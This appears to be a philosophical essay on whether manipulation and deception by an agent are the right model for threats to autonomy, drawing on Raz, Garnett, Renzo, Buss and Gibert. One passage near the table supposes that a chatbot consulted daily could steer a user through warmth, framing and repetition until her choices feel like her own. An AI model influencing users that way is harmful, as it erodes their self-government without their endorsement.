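# Manipulation and deception as models of interference with autonomy, and the structural influence they may miss

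## Autonomy, heteronomy and the kinds of influence in dispute

Autonomy is self-government, which means deciding and living by reasons and commitments that are one's own. Its opposite, heteronomy, is government by something other than oneself. Doctors and philosophers appeal to autonomy to explain why a surgeon needs the patient's consent, or why a government should hesitate before it overrules an adult for her own good. They also appeal to it when they ask how outside influence can take a person's decisions away from her. Most answers start from manipulation and deception, in which one person steers another through tricks, pressure or false beliefs. Critics reply that much influence doesn't come from one person steering another. People absorb it from their upbringing, from institutions and, more recently, from recommendation systems and AI chatbots, often slowly and alongside millions of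 others. The disagreement is over whether manipulation and deception are a good model for judging these other kinds of influence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), everything people do is a response to circumstances over which they have no control. A theory of autonomy therefore has to separate the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Most theories do so with two kinds of condition. Competency conditions concern abilities, such as clear reasoning and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires a person acts on are in some sense hers, often because she would endorse them on reflection. An influence can damage one without the other. For example, weeks of nagging may wear down someone's self-control without changing her values, while an upbringing may produce a disciplined,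 clear-thinking adult whose aims came from other people's prejudices.

The degree of autonomy at issue also matters. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, since this status protects them from other people's unwanted guidance. Even if advertising leaves shoppers short of the ideal, it does not follow that others may treat them paternalistically.

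The Greeks called a city-state autonomous when it governed itself. McCarty (2016), in *About the Groundwork*, credits Immanuel Kant with bringing the term from politics into ethics and introducing "heteronomy" there as its opposite. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) defines autonomy as the property through which the will is a law to itself. The will is heteronomous when it takes its law from some object that it wants. "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" is a heteronomous principle, whereas the moral command forbids the lie even if no disgrace would follow. For Kant, then, a person's own inclinations can be a source of heteronomy even when nobody is manipulating them. Scholars disagree about what he meant the words to describe. McCarty says they describe wills and principles but never actions, while Onora O'Neill, in *Autonomy* (2003), says they describe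 principles of action and not individual selves. Today's debate is mostly about personal autonomy, which extends beyond moral duty to any part of life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, personal autonomy comes in degrees and has little connection with morality, whereas every rational being has Kantian autonomy.

Personal autonomy can be local, concerning a particular choice or activity, or global, concerning a person or a whole life. An addicted smoker may run her life capably but have no control over her smoking. Diana Meyers, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* surveys, separates the capacity to decide in particular situations from the capacity to decide large questions, such as whether to become a mother or pursue a career. On her view, a girl raised to value marriage above financial independence may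 learn to make everyday choices well but never regard certain lives as open to her. Marina Oshana treats autonomy as global. She takes it to be a lasting condition in which a person has real power over the choices that direct her life, so a slave lacks it however well she reasons. The distinction matters to the dispute about influence because a trick usually spoils one decision, while slow influence may distort the overall pattern of a person's decisions even if each one looks sound. A critic who examines those decisions one at a time will find little to object to.

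### Irving and Tonya

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Tonya plans to do Y and Irving wants her to do X instead. Y might be taking a job in another city, and X staying where she is.

Irving uses rational persuasion if he offers reasons and evidence that Tonya can assess. For example, he might set out the rents and the salary and let her check the sums. She may still go, and he has no complaint if she does.

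Coercion is getting someone to act by threats or force that leave her no reasonable alternative. Irving could lock Tonya in the flat on the day her train leaves, or threaten to have her brother beaten if she boards it. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls the locked door physical coercion and the threat volitional coercion, because only the threat works through something Tonya herself does.

Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one takes to be false. Irving deceives Tonya if he persuades her that the employer has withdrawn the offer. He can do this without lying because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a true statement that implies a falsehood can deceive. For example, he could say that the company has dismissed people and leave out that it did so ten years ago. If he repeats a false rumour that he believes,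 he misleads her, but many philosophers would not call this deception because they hold that deception must be intentional. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defended a wider definition without that requirement.

Manipulation is influence that works through trickery, pressure or weaknesses in a person's reasoning, and is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Irving might make Tonya feel guilty for wanting to leave, nag her every evening, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Most of these tactics have everyday names, such as the guilt trip, emotional blackmail and gaslighting. They are very different from the wholesale reprogramming of minds that philosophers of free will also call "manipulation". Many writers count deception as a form of manipulation, so the two are often discussed together.

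The exact definition of manipulation is disputed, and so is its border with innocent influence. If Y were seriously immoral, for example, Irving might not be manipulating Tonya by making her feel guilty about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records a similar disagreement among AI researchers about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The four categories also do not cover every way one person can influence another. A candidate who dresses smartly for an interview influences the interviewer while giving her very little evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day, yet few would say that he rationally persuaded, deceived, coerced or manipulated her.

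### What it means to call manipulation a paradigm

To treat something as a paradigm is to recognise and judge other cases by their likeness to it. Shlomo Cohen (2025), whose book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on manipulation, thinks the concept of manipulation works this way. In his view, instances of manipulation resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees, and there is no set of conditions that they must all meet.

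The literature on coercion shows how much an analysis can depend on the model it starts from. The standard example is the robber who says "Your money or your life", and Robert Nozick's 1969 article, which shaped most later discussion, concentrated on threats. Philosophers then had to decide how far each new case resembled a threat. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg called this coercion although it is an offer, because she has no acceptable alternative. Other writers, as Kiener recounts, objected to this starting point and took imprisonment as the paradigm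 instead. Writers on medical ethics pointed to patients whom staff treat by force, where there may be no threat or offer to analyse.

The manipulation model rests on a similar choice about autonomy. It takes manipulation and deception by an agent as the central cases, through which other threats to autonomy should be understood. Much of the literature leans this way. In 2003, Patricia Greenspan called coercion and deception "the usual categories of intentional interference with another agent's autonomy", and placed manipulation partly in each. But other choices are possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, the favourite examples in work on the subject are brainwashing and addiction. A brainwasher resembles a manipulator on a grand scale, but an addiction may involve no other person.

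Someone who calls manipulation the paradigm of heteronomous influence might mean that it is the clearest case, the most serious case, or the only case. These claims need different evidence. A drinker who hates his craving, which nobody planted in him, is a strong counterexample to the claim that manipulation is the only case, but not to the claim that it is the clearest. The clearest cases also need not be the most serious. When someone lies to a friend about a dinner reservation to protect a surprise party, the lie is clearly deception, but the friend loses almost nothing. A girl whose upbringing keeps her from considering most careers may lose far more, even though philosophers disagree about whether to describe the loss as heteronomy.

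The manipulation model does not require manipulation to be the only kind of interference with autonomy. It does require that the features that make manipulation a clear case also make it bad, because otherwise manipulation is a poor guide to less clear cases. Iago's treatment of Othello is as clear as such cases get, since a schemer with a hidden aim picks out one man and works on him until he believes his wife is unfaithful. Joseph Raz and Michael Garnett, for whom subjection to another person's will is a distinctive kind of loss, would say that the schemer is essential to what goes wrong, whereas a critic would say that his presence only makes the wrong easy to see.

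### Three questions about any influence

Irving intends to influence Tonya in particular, and several of his tactics could succeed in an afternoon. Other influences can have some of these features without the others, so it helps to ask separately whether someone intends the change, whether the influence targets this person or reaches her along with everyone else, and whether it works at once or builds up over time.

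Answering any one of these questions leaves the others open. Irving's nagging has an agent and a target, and works only by accumulation. Anyone who walks past a white object under red light immediately forms a false belief about its colour, even if nobody arranged the lighting. Influence is structural if it comes from institutions, norms, incentives or technical systems, whether or not anyone intends it. It is sustained if it works by accumulation over many encounters rather than through any single act. Influence is often both, but nagging is sustained without being structural.

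| Case | Agent behind it? | Targets this person? | At once or by accumulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A con man's lie | Yes | Yes | At once |
| An advertisement shown to millions | Yes | No | Mostly by accumulation |
| A norm learned in childhood | No single one | No | By accumulation |
| A chatbot consulted daily for years | Doubtful | Fits her, though perhaps nobody chose her | By accumulation |

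The con man is an easy case for the deception model of interference with autonomy. In a single telephone call, he persuades a pensioner to move her savings to an account he controls by telling her that her bank is about to fail.

The advertisement still has a designer who wants sales, but he has never heard of the woman watching. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith nevertheless called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and likened its target to a man whom demons fill with passions for silk shirts and orange squash. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience or undermines its autonomy, and Michael Phillips (1997) gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overrate its power. These replies weaken Galbraith's picture of the viewer, but they are less decisive against the worry that a weak influence, repeated for years across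 a whole market, has a significant cumulative effect.

The childhood norm has too many agents to single one out as the source. Suppose a girl learns that a good wife puts her husband's wishes before her own. Her parents and teachers may well intend to teach her this, but they did not devise the norm, and she would have learned it from the neighbours if they had kept quiet. No one chose her as a target either, since any girl in the town would have been taught the same thing. By the time she is old enough to reflect on the norm, it may have shaped the standards she uses to judge it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls this the problem of origins. If outside influence has produced a person's endorsement of her own values, it is hard to see how that endorsement makes them hers.

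The chatbot fits the table worst. The company that runs it may want her to keep coming back and have no view on whether she should leave her husband. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate cases in which people are misled but no identifiable human intention accounts for it. Targeting is just as hard to classify. The replies respond to what this user has typed, so they can suit her more closely than any broadcast advertisement, even though perhaps nobody picked her out. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how the influence might work, through warmth, framing and gentle repetition that makes one course of action feel like the user's own idea, and concludes: "Each act of delegation is small; the aggregate is a transfer of agency." That is an argument about what could happen over the years, and it does not settle whether a given user has lost anything.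 People also delegate decisions knowingly. A woman who takes her tax questions to the same accountant every spring, and could go elsewhere if she came to doubt him, is governing herself when she does so.

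## The case for manipulation and deception: being ruled by another's will

The case for the manipulation model starts from the literal meaning of self-government. If a person governs her own life, nobody else does, and anyone who tricks or threatens her into serving his purposes takes away some of her self-government. Circumstances also shape her life, but they have no purposes for her to serve. Defenders of the model think this difference makes manipulation and deception such clear cases of heteronomy.

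### Raz's third condition

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, made the idea part of a theory of political freedom in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. In *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Burra (2016) sets out three conditions that Raz thinks such a life requires. The first is a set of mental abilities: rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. The second is an adequate range of options. The third is independence, which Raz explains as freedom from coercion and manipulation.

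Raz invented two characters to show how a person's options can be inadequate for autonomy. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole where he will spend the rest of his life, with enough to eat and nothing to decide except small matters like when to eat. The Hounded Woman shares an island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so she can think only of staying alive. Neither is autonomous, although nobody has done anything to them. Raz therefore never held that coercion and manipulation are the only ways to lose autonomy.

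Raz lists independence separately because someone can have sound abilities and plenty of options and still have another person decide for her. Suppose a clear-headed widow has a nephew who wants her house. He brings up burglaries whenever he visits, until she sells it to him cheaply. She could have stayed, moved to the coast or sold to a stranger, and she planned the sale competently. The problem was the nephew's part in her decision, which neither of Raz's other conditions covers.

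Coercion usually removes options. A gunman who threatens to break a pianist's fingers leaves him without an adequate choice, even if he could later make a good life away from the piano. Raz treats coercion separately from the options condition because he thinks it can wrong someone even when the lost options hardly matter. A person who coerces another may treat her as though she were not an autonomous agent, which is an insult in a way that a storm closing a road is not. Raz even claims that deliberate interference always invades autonomy, while natural conditions that leave a person in the same position need not. Other philosophers dispute that intention makes this difference. Some philosophers of free will give a manipulator's will similar importance. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, group these views together and argue that they face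 various difficulties.

Whether coercion insults anyone depends on who does it and why. According to Burra, Raz thinks an ideal liberal state committed to protecting its citizens' autonomy could coerce them without insulting them. Raz therefore objects to a certain relationship between people, which compulsion alone does not create. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that his account is "deeply relational", perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated.

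This kind of insult does not depend on harm. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two grounds for thinking that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong. On Kantian grounds, they deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. On welfarist grounds, they displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. If the widow turns out to be happier in a flat, the welfarist objection is weaker, but her nephew has treated her with the same disrespect.

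### Subjection to a foreign will

In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett holds that a person is autonomous to the extent that other people would find it hard to subject her to their wills. Autonomy, on this view, consists entirely of something like Raz's independence condition. Garnett prefers to discuss a person's options under the heading of freedom, and regards this difference from Raz as largely terminological.

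Garnett calls this a "pure social view" because it defines autonomy entirely by a relation to other people. Many theories instead define it by a person's ability to reflect on her own desires, and others combine psychological requirements with social ones, such as the absence of coercion. Garnett complains that the combined theories tend to become lists without a rationale. He also avoids a problem for theories of authenticity. If self-rule is just the absence of rule by others, he can explain it without first deciding which desires belong to a person's true self.

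The account begins with the ordinary idea of getting someone to do something, which comes in degrees. A gets B to do x when A acts to bring it about that B does x, and succeeds. If A's action greatly raises the probability that B will do x, A has clearly got her to do it. If B would very likely have done x anyway, A has got her to do it only slightly, if at all.

People often get one another to do things, and usually there is nothing wrong with it. Garnett therefore adds two conditions, and A does not subject B to his will if either one is met.

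He calls one of them the reasonable resistance condition, and it applies to threats and offers. A does not subject B to his will if B believes the consequences of refusing would not have been bad enough to make refusal unreasonable. The condition concerns what B believes, so a bluff can subject her as effectively as a real threat. Garnett leaves open how to interpret "unreasonable". A strict interpreter might require extreme hardship, while a lenient one might excuse a timid worker who obeys his boss because he dreads an argument. Garnett leans towards taking account of the person's psychology, since his question is whether someone has been subjected, not whether she deserves blame for giving in.

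Under the other condition, conformity of wills, A does not subject B to his will when B would endorse A's intention if she knew what he intended her to do and by what means. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will. But if the hypnotist also plants a desire to buy the hypnotist's book, that desire does subject the smoker to the hypnotist's will. A person's endorsement counts only if it does not result from earlier subjection. Garnett acknowledges that this makes the definition refer to itself, but denies that it is viciously circular. Tracing the history back must eventually lead to either an action that nobody else intentionally influenced or an influence that the person did not endorse.

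To see how the conditions work, suppose Tonya believes Irving's lie that the job offer has been withdrawn, and unpacks. He has got her to stay, and to a high degree, because she would almost certainly have left if he had kept quiet. The reasonable resistance condition cannot clear him, since he made no threat or offer that she might have refused. The conformity of wills condition could clear him only if Tonya would endorse his plan to keep her at home with a lie. She would not, so he has subjected her to his will.

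Small changes to the story affect whether Irving subjects Tonya to his will. If he threatens to stop lending her his car, he does not subject her to his will even if she stays, because she can reasonably accept the loss. A threat to have her brother beaten does subject her to his will, because she cannot reasonably refuse. A threat to end their friendship is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how bad an alternative must be before it is unreasonable to expect her to accept it. Suppose instead that Tonya knows she accepts any job when an employer flatters her, and she has asked Irving to keep her from the next one by whatever trick would work. She would endorse his lie, so it no longer subjects her to another's will. But if she asked only because Irving had spent years teaching her to distrust herself, her endorsement does not stop the lie from subjecting her to his will.

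Surprisingly, the conformity condition may count influence as illegitimate even when most people would call it rational persuasion. Garnett imagines a parent who does not want anyone to convince her that her missing child is probably dead. He thinks that anyone who convinces her anyway subjects her to their will. The example does not depend on any trick, and evidence that she could assess for herself might be enough. Under this condition, the legitimacy of an influence therefore depends on the person's own attitude to it, and the method matters only because people seldom endorse being lied to. This suits a theory of self-government, but it gives trickery a smaller role than one might expect from the manipulation model.

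### Resistance that does not depend on luck

Garnett designed his account of autonomy to assess whole lives, not individual decisions such as a patient's consent or the signing of a contract. On his account, a person's autonomy depends on how well she could resist other people's control, and not simply on whether anyone has controlled her so far. A gullible man therefore lacks autonomy even if he never meets a swindler, and a shrewd pensioner who once loses her savings to a con man over the telephone may still be highly autonomous. Garnett can object that the con man subjected her to his will, but he cannot say that one call made her life heteronomous.

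The same reasoning applies to a slave whose master inherited him, has no interest in owning slaves and leaves him largely alone. The law lets the master change that at any time, so Garnett concludes that the slave is as susceptible to control as one with a cruel master. This idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which freedom means secure independence from other people's power. Republican writers have concentrated on coercion and legal protection against it, and Garnett extends the idea to psychological manipulation and personal defences.

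He calls these defences "autonomy traits". They include legal protection and a sense of one's own worth, by which he means confidence in one's competence to form true beliefs and make good decisions. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, Gregory hides his crimes from his new wife, Paula, by convincing her that she is losing her mind. A person in Paula's position assumes that other people's judgement is better than hers. She is easy to direct because she is inclined to drop a belief as soon as someone disagrees with it, even if her reasons for it still look good to her.

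Critical reflection is also an autonomy trait. Garnett compares two schools, Enlightened College and Indoctrination High. Both teach beliefs and values that they take to be correct, but only Enlightened College teaches its pupils to question them. A typical graduate of Indoctrination High still acts as an adult just as his teachers intended. The Enlightened College graduate has revised much of what she learned. Even where she hasn't, her teachers have less control over her, because they could never be sure that she would keep the beliefs they gave her.

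Garnett argues that theorists who define autonomy as critical reflection are right to value reflection, but for the wrong reason. In his view, it matters because a reflective person is hard to rule. This implies that arrogance and isolation can also increase autonomy, since an arrogant man who never takes advice is hard to rule, and so is a hermit. Garnett accepts this implication. He replies that autonomy is one good among several, that people need enough of it and not the maximum, and that they can get enough from traits that are worth having anyway.

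### How a manipulator uses his victim's judgement

Garnett explains what it is for one person's will to prevail over another's. The philosopher Massimo Renzo is more concerned with how manipulators make their will prevail, and argues that they do it by exploiting their victims' own powers of deliberation. Someone who drugs a woman or knocks her unconscious also prevents her from doing what she has reason to do, but he does not manipulate her, because he stops her from deliberating, and manipulation depends on the victim's deliberation.

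In one of Renzo's examples, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. Bianca concludes that she must kill Clint to save innocent people. She has considered the evidence and acted on a decent motive, and the result is what Al wanted. If she had cared less about strangers or paid less attention to the evidence, she would have been less useful to him. Renzo thinks the wrong is so insidious because the more the victim tries to do what she has reason to do, the more she fails.

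This helps explain why manipulation feels like a violation. A burglary victim knows that the burglar got past her defences, but Bianca, when she learns the truth, has to recognise that she carried out Al's plan because she was following her own conscience. She did the planning and took the risk for an end she would have rejected.

The explanation also covers manipulation that leads to a good result. Suppose a man persuades a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy solely by convincing her that it will impress the boss. Renzo would say that he has led her to do something she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. She has lost nothing, but he has still replaced her judgement about the policy with his calculation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing on online manipulation, make a similar distinction. *Autonomy and online manipulation* quotes their view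 that manipulation can lead people to "act toward ends they have not chosen" or for reasons that are not authentically their own. It adds that they don't make clear whether manipulation always undermines autonomy or only often does.

Renzo grants Sarah Buss's point that Bianca exercises her agency as fully as she would if an optical illusion had misled her, and he does not claim that manipulation destroys a person's capacity to act. He looks for the wrong in what Al did to her. Buss draws a more sceptical conclusion about autonomy. Sophie Gibert, whom Renzo answers in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), goes further and denies that manipulation involves any distinctive wrong beyond the infringement of other rights.

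### Someone to answer for it

The model also has practical advantages, because when one person manipulates another, there is a wrongdoer. A pensioner who moves her savings because of a baseless rumour about her bank has been unlucky, and there may be nobody to pursue. If a con man invented the rumour to get at her money, the police can look for him and a court can convict him.

The victim also has her own complaint, and Renzo works out what it entitles her to. A man who manipulates a woman into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes her the extra cost. If he manipulates her into breaking with her family, he owes her help in reconciling with them. Renzo applies the same reasoning to Bianca's attack. If Clint can save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, he should kill Al, because Al has a duty to protect Bianca from the consequences of his deceit. If an optical illusion had misled her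 instead, there would be no deceiver to owe her that protection.

Finally, with this model, we can often say quite precisely what has to stop. The hypnotist in Garnett's example may keep helping her client quit smoking, but she must leave out the suggestion about the book unless she explains it and the client agrees. In general, a person who wants to influence someone legitimately can find out whether the other person would object to the aim or the method. There is no such remedy for a norm that a girl absorbs from an entire town, because no single person could withdraw it.

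These advantages are a reason to check whether someone is responsible for an influence, but they are not evidence that anyone is.

### The husband who never gives an order

Garnett describes a case of subjection without manipulation. A husband is prone to violent rages when his desires go unsatisfied, and his wife's only reasonable choice is to make sure he gets what he wants. He does not aim to make her do this, and he hardly thinks about her. Since he never acts in order to direct her, he does not subject her to his will. Garnett holds that she is still subject to it, and that being subject to it is what matters for her autonomy.

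He therefore rewrites the definition from the victim's side. B is subject to A's will only if A's desire for some outcome leads B to try to bring that outcome about. The further requirements depend on how the desire has its effect:

- If it works by changing B's options, neither of the two exempting conditions may hold. B must have no reasonable way to refuse, and she must not endorse what is happening.
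- If it works in any other way, such as by changing what B wants or believes, A must intend to bring about her action, and she must be someone who would not endorse that intention.

Suppose the husband likes his dinner at six. His wife starts cooking at five because she knows he will lose his temper if it is late, so his desire leads her to satisfy it, and she cannot reasonably refuse. The conformity condition is hard to apply here, because it concerns whether she would endorse his intention, and he has none. But she would presumably not endorse living at the mercy of his temper, and if the condition is read to cover that, she is subject to his will.

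This concedes part of the critics' argument. The husband has not lied, played tricks or threatened his wife to get his dinner, so anyone who looked only for acts of manipulation would miss how completely his wishes govern her day. If she and the pensioner have suffered the same kind of loss, then manipulation is one cause of that loss, and the subjection is what matters. The concession weakens the practical advantages less, because the wife can still name the man who is to blame and say that the violence must stop, even though he never had a plan.

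The example of the slave with the indifferent master extends the concession, because that master may want nothing from him. The master already behaves well by the standards of slave owners, so solving the problem requires changing the law rather than his behaviour. Garnett makes a similar point about ideology. No slave owner could constantly watch and punish more than a handful of people, so systems of slavery also relied on teaching slaves that they were unfit to be anything else. An account that starts with one person's will therefore also gives grounds to condemn laws and systems of belief.

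Critics of the model want to account for structural influence too. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar discuss AI systems that use people's data to shape their behaviour. They find structural objections, which concern the wider arrangements, more convincing than interactional ones, which concern what one party does to another. Garnett can accept structural objections only to arrangements that put people in someone's power. In his view, a law reduces the slave's autonomy because it gives somebody power over the slave. A law or custom that narrowed people's lives without putting them in anyone's power would not reduce their autonomy in his sense.

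Garnett also keeps the intention requirement for influence on people's preferences. A husband might never raise his voice but sulk for days whenever his wife disagrees with him. After twenty years she shares his opinions, his friends and his low view of her old ambitions, and she no longer notices the sulking. He never meant this to happen, so on Garnett's definition her new preferences do not make her subject to his will. Yet his desires may have shaped her life as much as the violent husband's have shaped his wife's. One sensible reason to require intention here is that couples often pick up each other's tastes without either ruling the other. But the conformity condition could already exempt most of these couples, since a man who learned to love opera from his wife is usually glad he did. It is therefore hard to see why intention should be necessary when someone's desires change another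 person's preferences but not when they change her options.

Garnett could reply that twenty years of giving way have made the wife easy to direct, so she has lost autonomy even if nobody is now directing her. This is plausible, but it defines her loss by what a manipulator could do, and her complaint may be about what has already happened. He could instead reply that she has lost freedom and not autonomy, since he allows that obstacles inside a person can restrict her options while she remains autonomous. But then understanding her loss requires looking beyond subjection to another's will.

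The same division appears in one of the critics' main examples, algorithmic curation, in which software selects the posts and advertisements that people see on social media. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that many cases of such curation lack. Suppose a company designs its feed to keep a man watching past midnight, using methods he would reject if he understood them. If a company can have a will, he is subject to it, because the company intends him to keep watching. The feed may also convince him that his neighbours are dangerous, although nobody at the company wanted that. He is not subject to anyone's will in believing this, even if the fear changes his life far more than the lost sleep does.

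## The objection that manipulation and deception are not chiefly wrongs against autonomy

Some critics of the manipulation model accept that manipulation is something one person does to another and that it is often wrong, but they doubt that a loss of self-government explains why it is wrong. If they are right, manipulation is a poor guide to other threats to autonomy because it is not a good example of such a threat.

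### Buss on choice and courtship

Sarah Buss gave this objection its best-known form in 2005. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation quotes, she writes that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her argument has two parts, one about what manipulation does to its victim and the other about what an autonomous person would object to.

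Buss points out that manipulation relies on the victim's ability to choose, as Renzo also holds, and does not usually take that ability away. When Tonya believes Irving's lie about the job offer, she still makes her own choice to stay, so on Buss's view Irving has not undermined her autonomy.

Whether this follows depends on what autonomy includes. If it depends only on a person's abilities and on whether her values are really hers, Buss is right, because the lie changes neither. Robert Noggle suggests a wider notion in the encyclopedia's entry. False beliefs about how to achieve one's ends make it harder to achieve them, and he thinks it plausible to call this a loss of some form of autonomy. Tonya, for example, had chosen a career in another city, but because of the lie she is unpacking in her old flat.

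If the employer's letter had been lost in the post, Tonya might have drawn the same false conclusion and stayed in the same flat. The appeal to her frustrated ends can therefore show that deception reduces autonomy, but only in the way that a postal error does. Anyone who thinks Irving did something worse to her autonomy has to add a further claim, such as Garnett's view that being subject to another person's will is itself the loss of autonomy, and Buss need not accept it.

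Greenspan resists the argument from choice in a different way. She describes a psychology class that trained its behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner of the room by rewarding him with approving looks. He could still lecture from the corner, but not to a friendly audience, because the students had made their approval depend on where he stood. Greenspan counts this as a violation of his autonomy even though nobody stopped him from standing anywhere. She argues that people want to act for reasons of their own, so the students' scheme itself gave him a reason to stay in the corner, and he didn't know about it.

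Greenspan's general view is that manipulation, when it is wrong, sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and she compares it to price-fixing. Customers of a price-fixing ring choose freely among the goods on sale but still have a complaint. The same is true in the professor's case, so a manipulator is not excused just because the victim made her own choice. But this complaint is largely about fairness, because the manipulator has taken more than his share of power over someone else's decision. Buss could accept the complaint and still say that autonomy has little to do with it.

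A common test for whether an influence interferes with autonomy is whether an autonomous person would rationally reject it. The other half of Buss's argument is that such a person often would not reject manipulation or deception. These, she writes, are "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship. A man falling in love may hide how eager he is, or let a woman think he just happened to have a spare ticket for her favourite band. Buss holds that romantic love often involves such behaviour and may even require it, so a clear-headed person who would want romance in her life has no reason to reject the manipulation that comes with it.

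A defender can answer that the tactics an autonomous person would accept are not the wrongful ones. A woman may be glad that her suitor played it cool but furious to learn he had questioned her friends to find out which insecurities to work on. She accepts courtship in general, but not everything he might do in its name. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* goes further, arguing on grounds of autonomy that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even if it involves no force or fraud and takes no advantage of anyone's desperation.

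This answer preserves the link between autonomy and wrongful manipulation, but, like Garnett's conformity condition, it makes the wrong depend on the person's own attitude as well as on the method. Greenspan reaches a similar position from cases outside romance. A teacher who feigns uncritical enthusiasm for her subject, or a friend who steers a melancholy man's attention towards the good things in his life, would defeat the purpose by explaining the tactic beforehand. Greenspan suggests that manipulation may be justified only if the person manipulated would endorse the process as well as the result. The melancholy man would probably endorse both.

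### Helping Tonya keep her resolve

Manipulation sometimes seems to protect a person's autonomy. Noggle supposes that Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away, perhaps by making her feel guilty about how worried her sister would be and exaggerating the worry. It would be odd to say simply that Irving undermined her autonomy, since he helped her carry out her own decision and resist a temptation she had judged bad for her.

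The simplest response is that Irving did nothing wrong, so the case doesn't threaten the view that manipulation is wrong when and because it undermines autonomy. But most people would think it better if he had found an honest way to help. His manipulation still seems pro tanto wrong, meaning that something counts against it even if other considerations outweigh that. If it increased Tonya's autonomy, the objection to it seems to come from somewhere other than autonomy.

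Noggle's preferred reply on the defender's behalf distinguishes Tonya's autonomy that evening from her autonomy over her life as a whole. Irving interferes with her choice that evening, which explains why honest help would have been better. But he also protects her power to direct her life, which explains why he was right to act if there was no honest way to help. Both the loss and the gain are in autonomy, so the defender needs no other value to explain the case. This won't satisfy people who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even for the sake of her greater autonomy overall.

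Renzo has a different explanation of what counts against Irving. He says that manipulating someone into reaching a goal of her own still fails to treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Irving has made Tonya's resolution his own project. She might reasonably be grateful afterwards and still want him never to do it again.

Either answer keeps autonomy in the explanation. But the case shows that Tonya could have been manipulated without now governing her life less than she otherwise would have, even though the manipulation model can tempt people to infer that she does. If the partner isolated and frightened her for years, Tonya might have ended up with far less autonomy had Irving been honest and failed to stop her.

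### Gibert's reduction to other rights

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Sophie Gibert (2023) rejects what she calls the Reasoning View, on which wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the victim's practical reasoning. She says most philosophers hold some version of this view, and she thinks it rests on the mistaken idea that manipulation is wrong when and because it prevents people from acting autonomously.

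Gibert's evidence consists of cases in which one person makes another's reasoning worse but, in her judgement, does nothing wrong. Parmer (2024) recounts several in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters will look cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe until he starts making risky, bad plays. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Gibert says the negotiator owes the man no apology, which suggests that he had no complaint at all, not even one that was outweighed by other considerations.

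On Gibert's Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of the target, specifically a right against interference. People sometimes call such rights "autonomy rights", but Gibert denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. This matters for the manipulation model because, on her view, studying how manipulation affects deliberation will not show whether an influence is wrong. To find that out, philosophers should ask what people have a right to be free from.

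The main objection is that Gibert has to introduce rights as she needs them. Parmer makes this objection using an example from Gibert's own article. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. This looks like wrongful manipulation, although Molly has taken nothing from Tom and hasn't lied to him. Gibert replies that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this reply ad hoc because Gibert offers no general theory of rights against interference that would imply such a right. He also doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation.

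The charge that this right is ad hoc is a little harsh, since many people who have never thought about manipulation would agree that Tom has a right not to be misled. But granting the right creates a problem for Gibert. Tom's complaint is that Molly set out to give him false beliefs on which to base a decision about his own life, which is very close to the complaint that the Reductive View was meant to replace.

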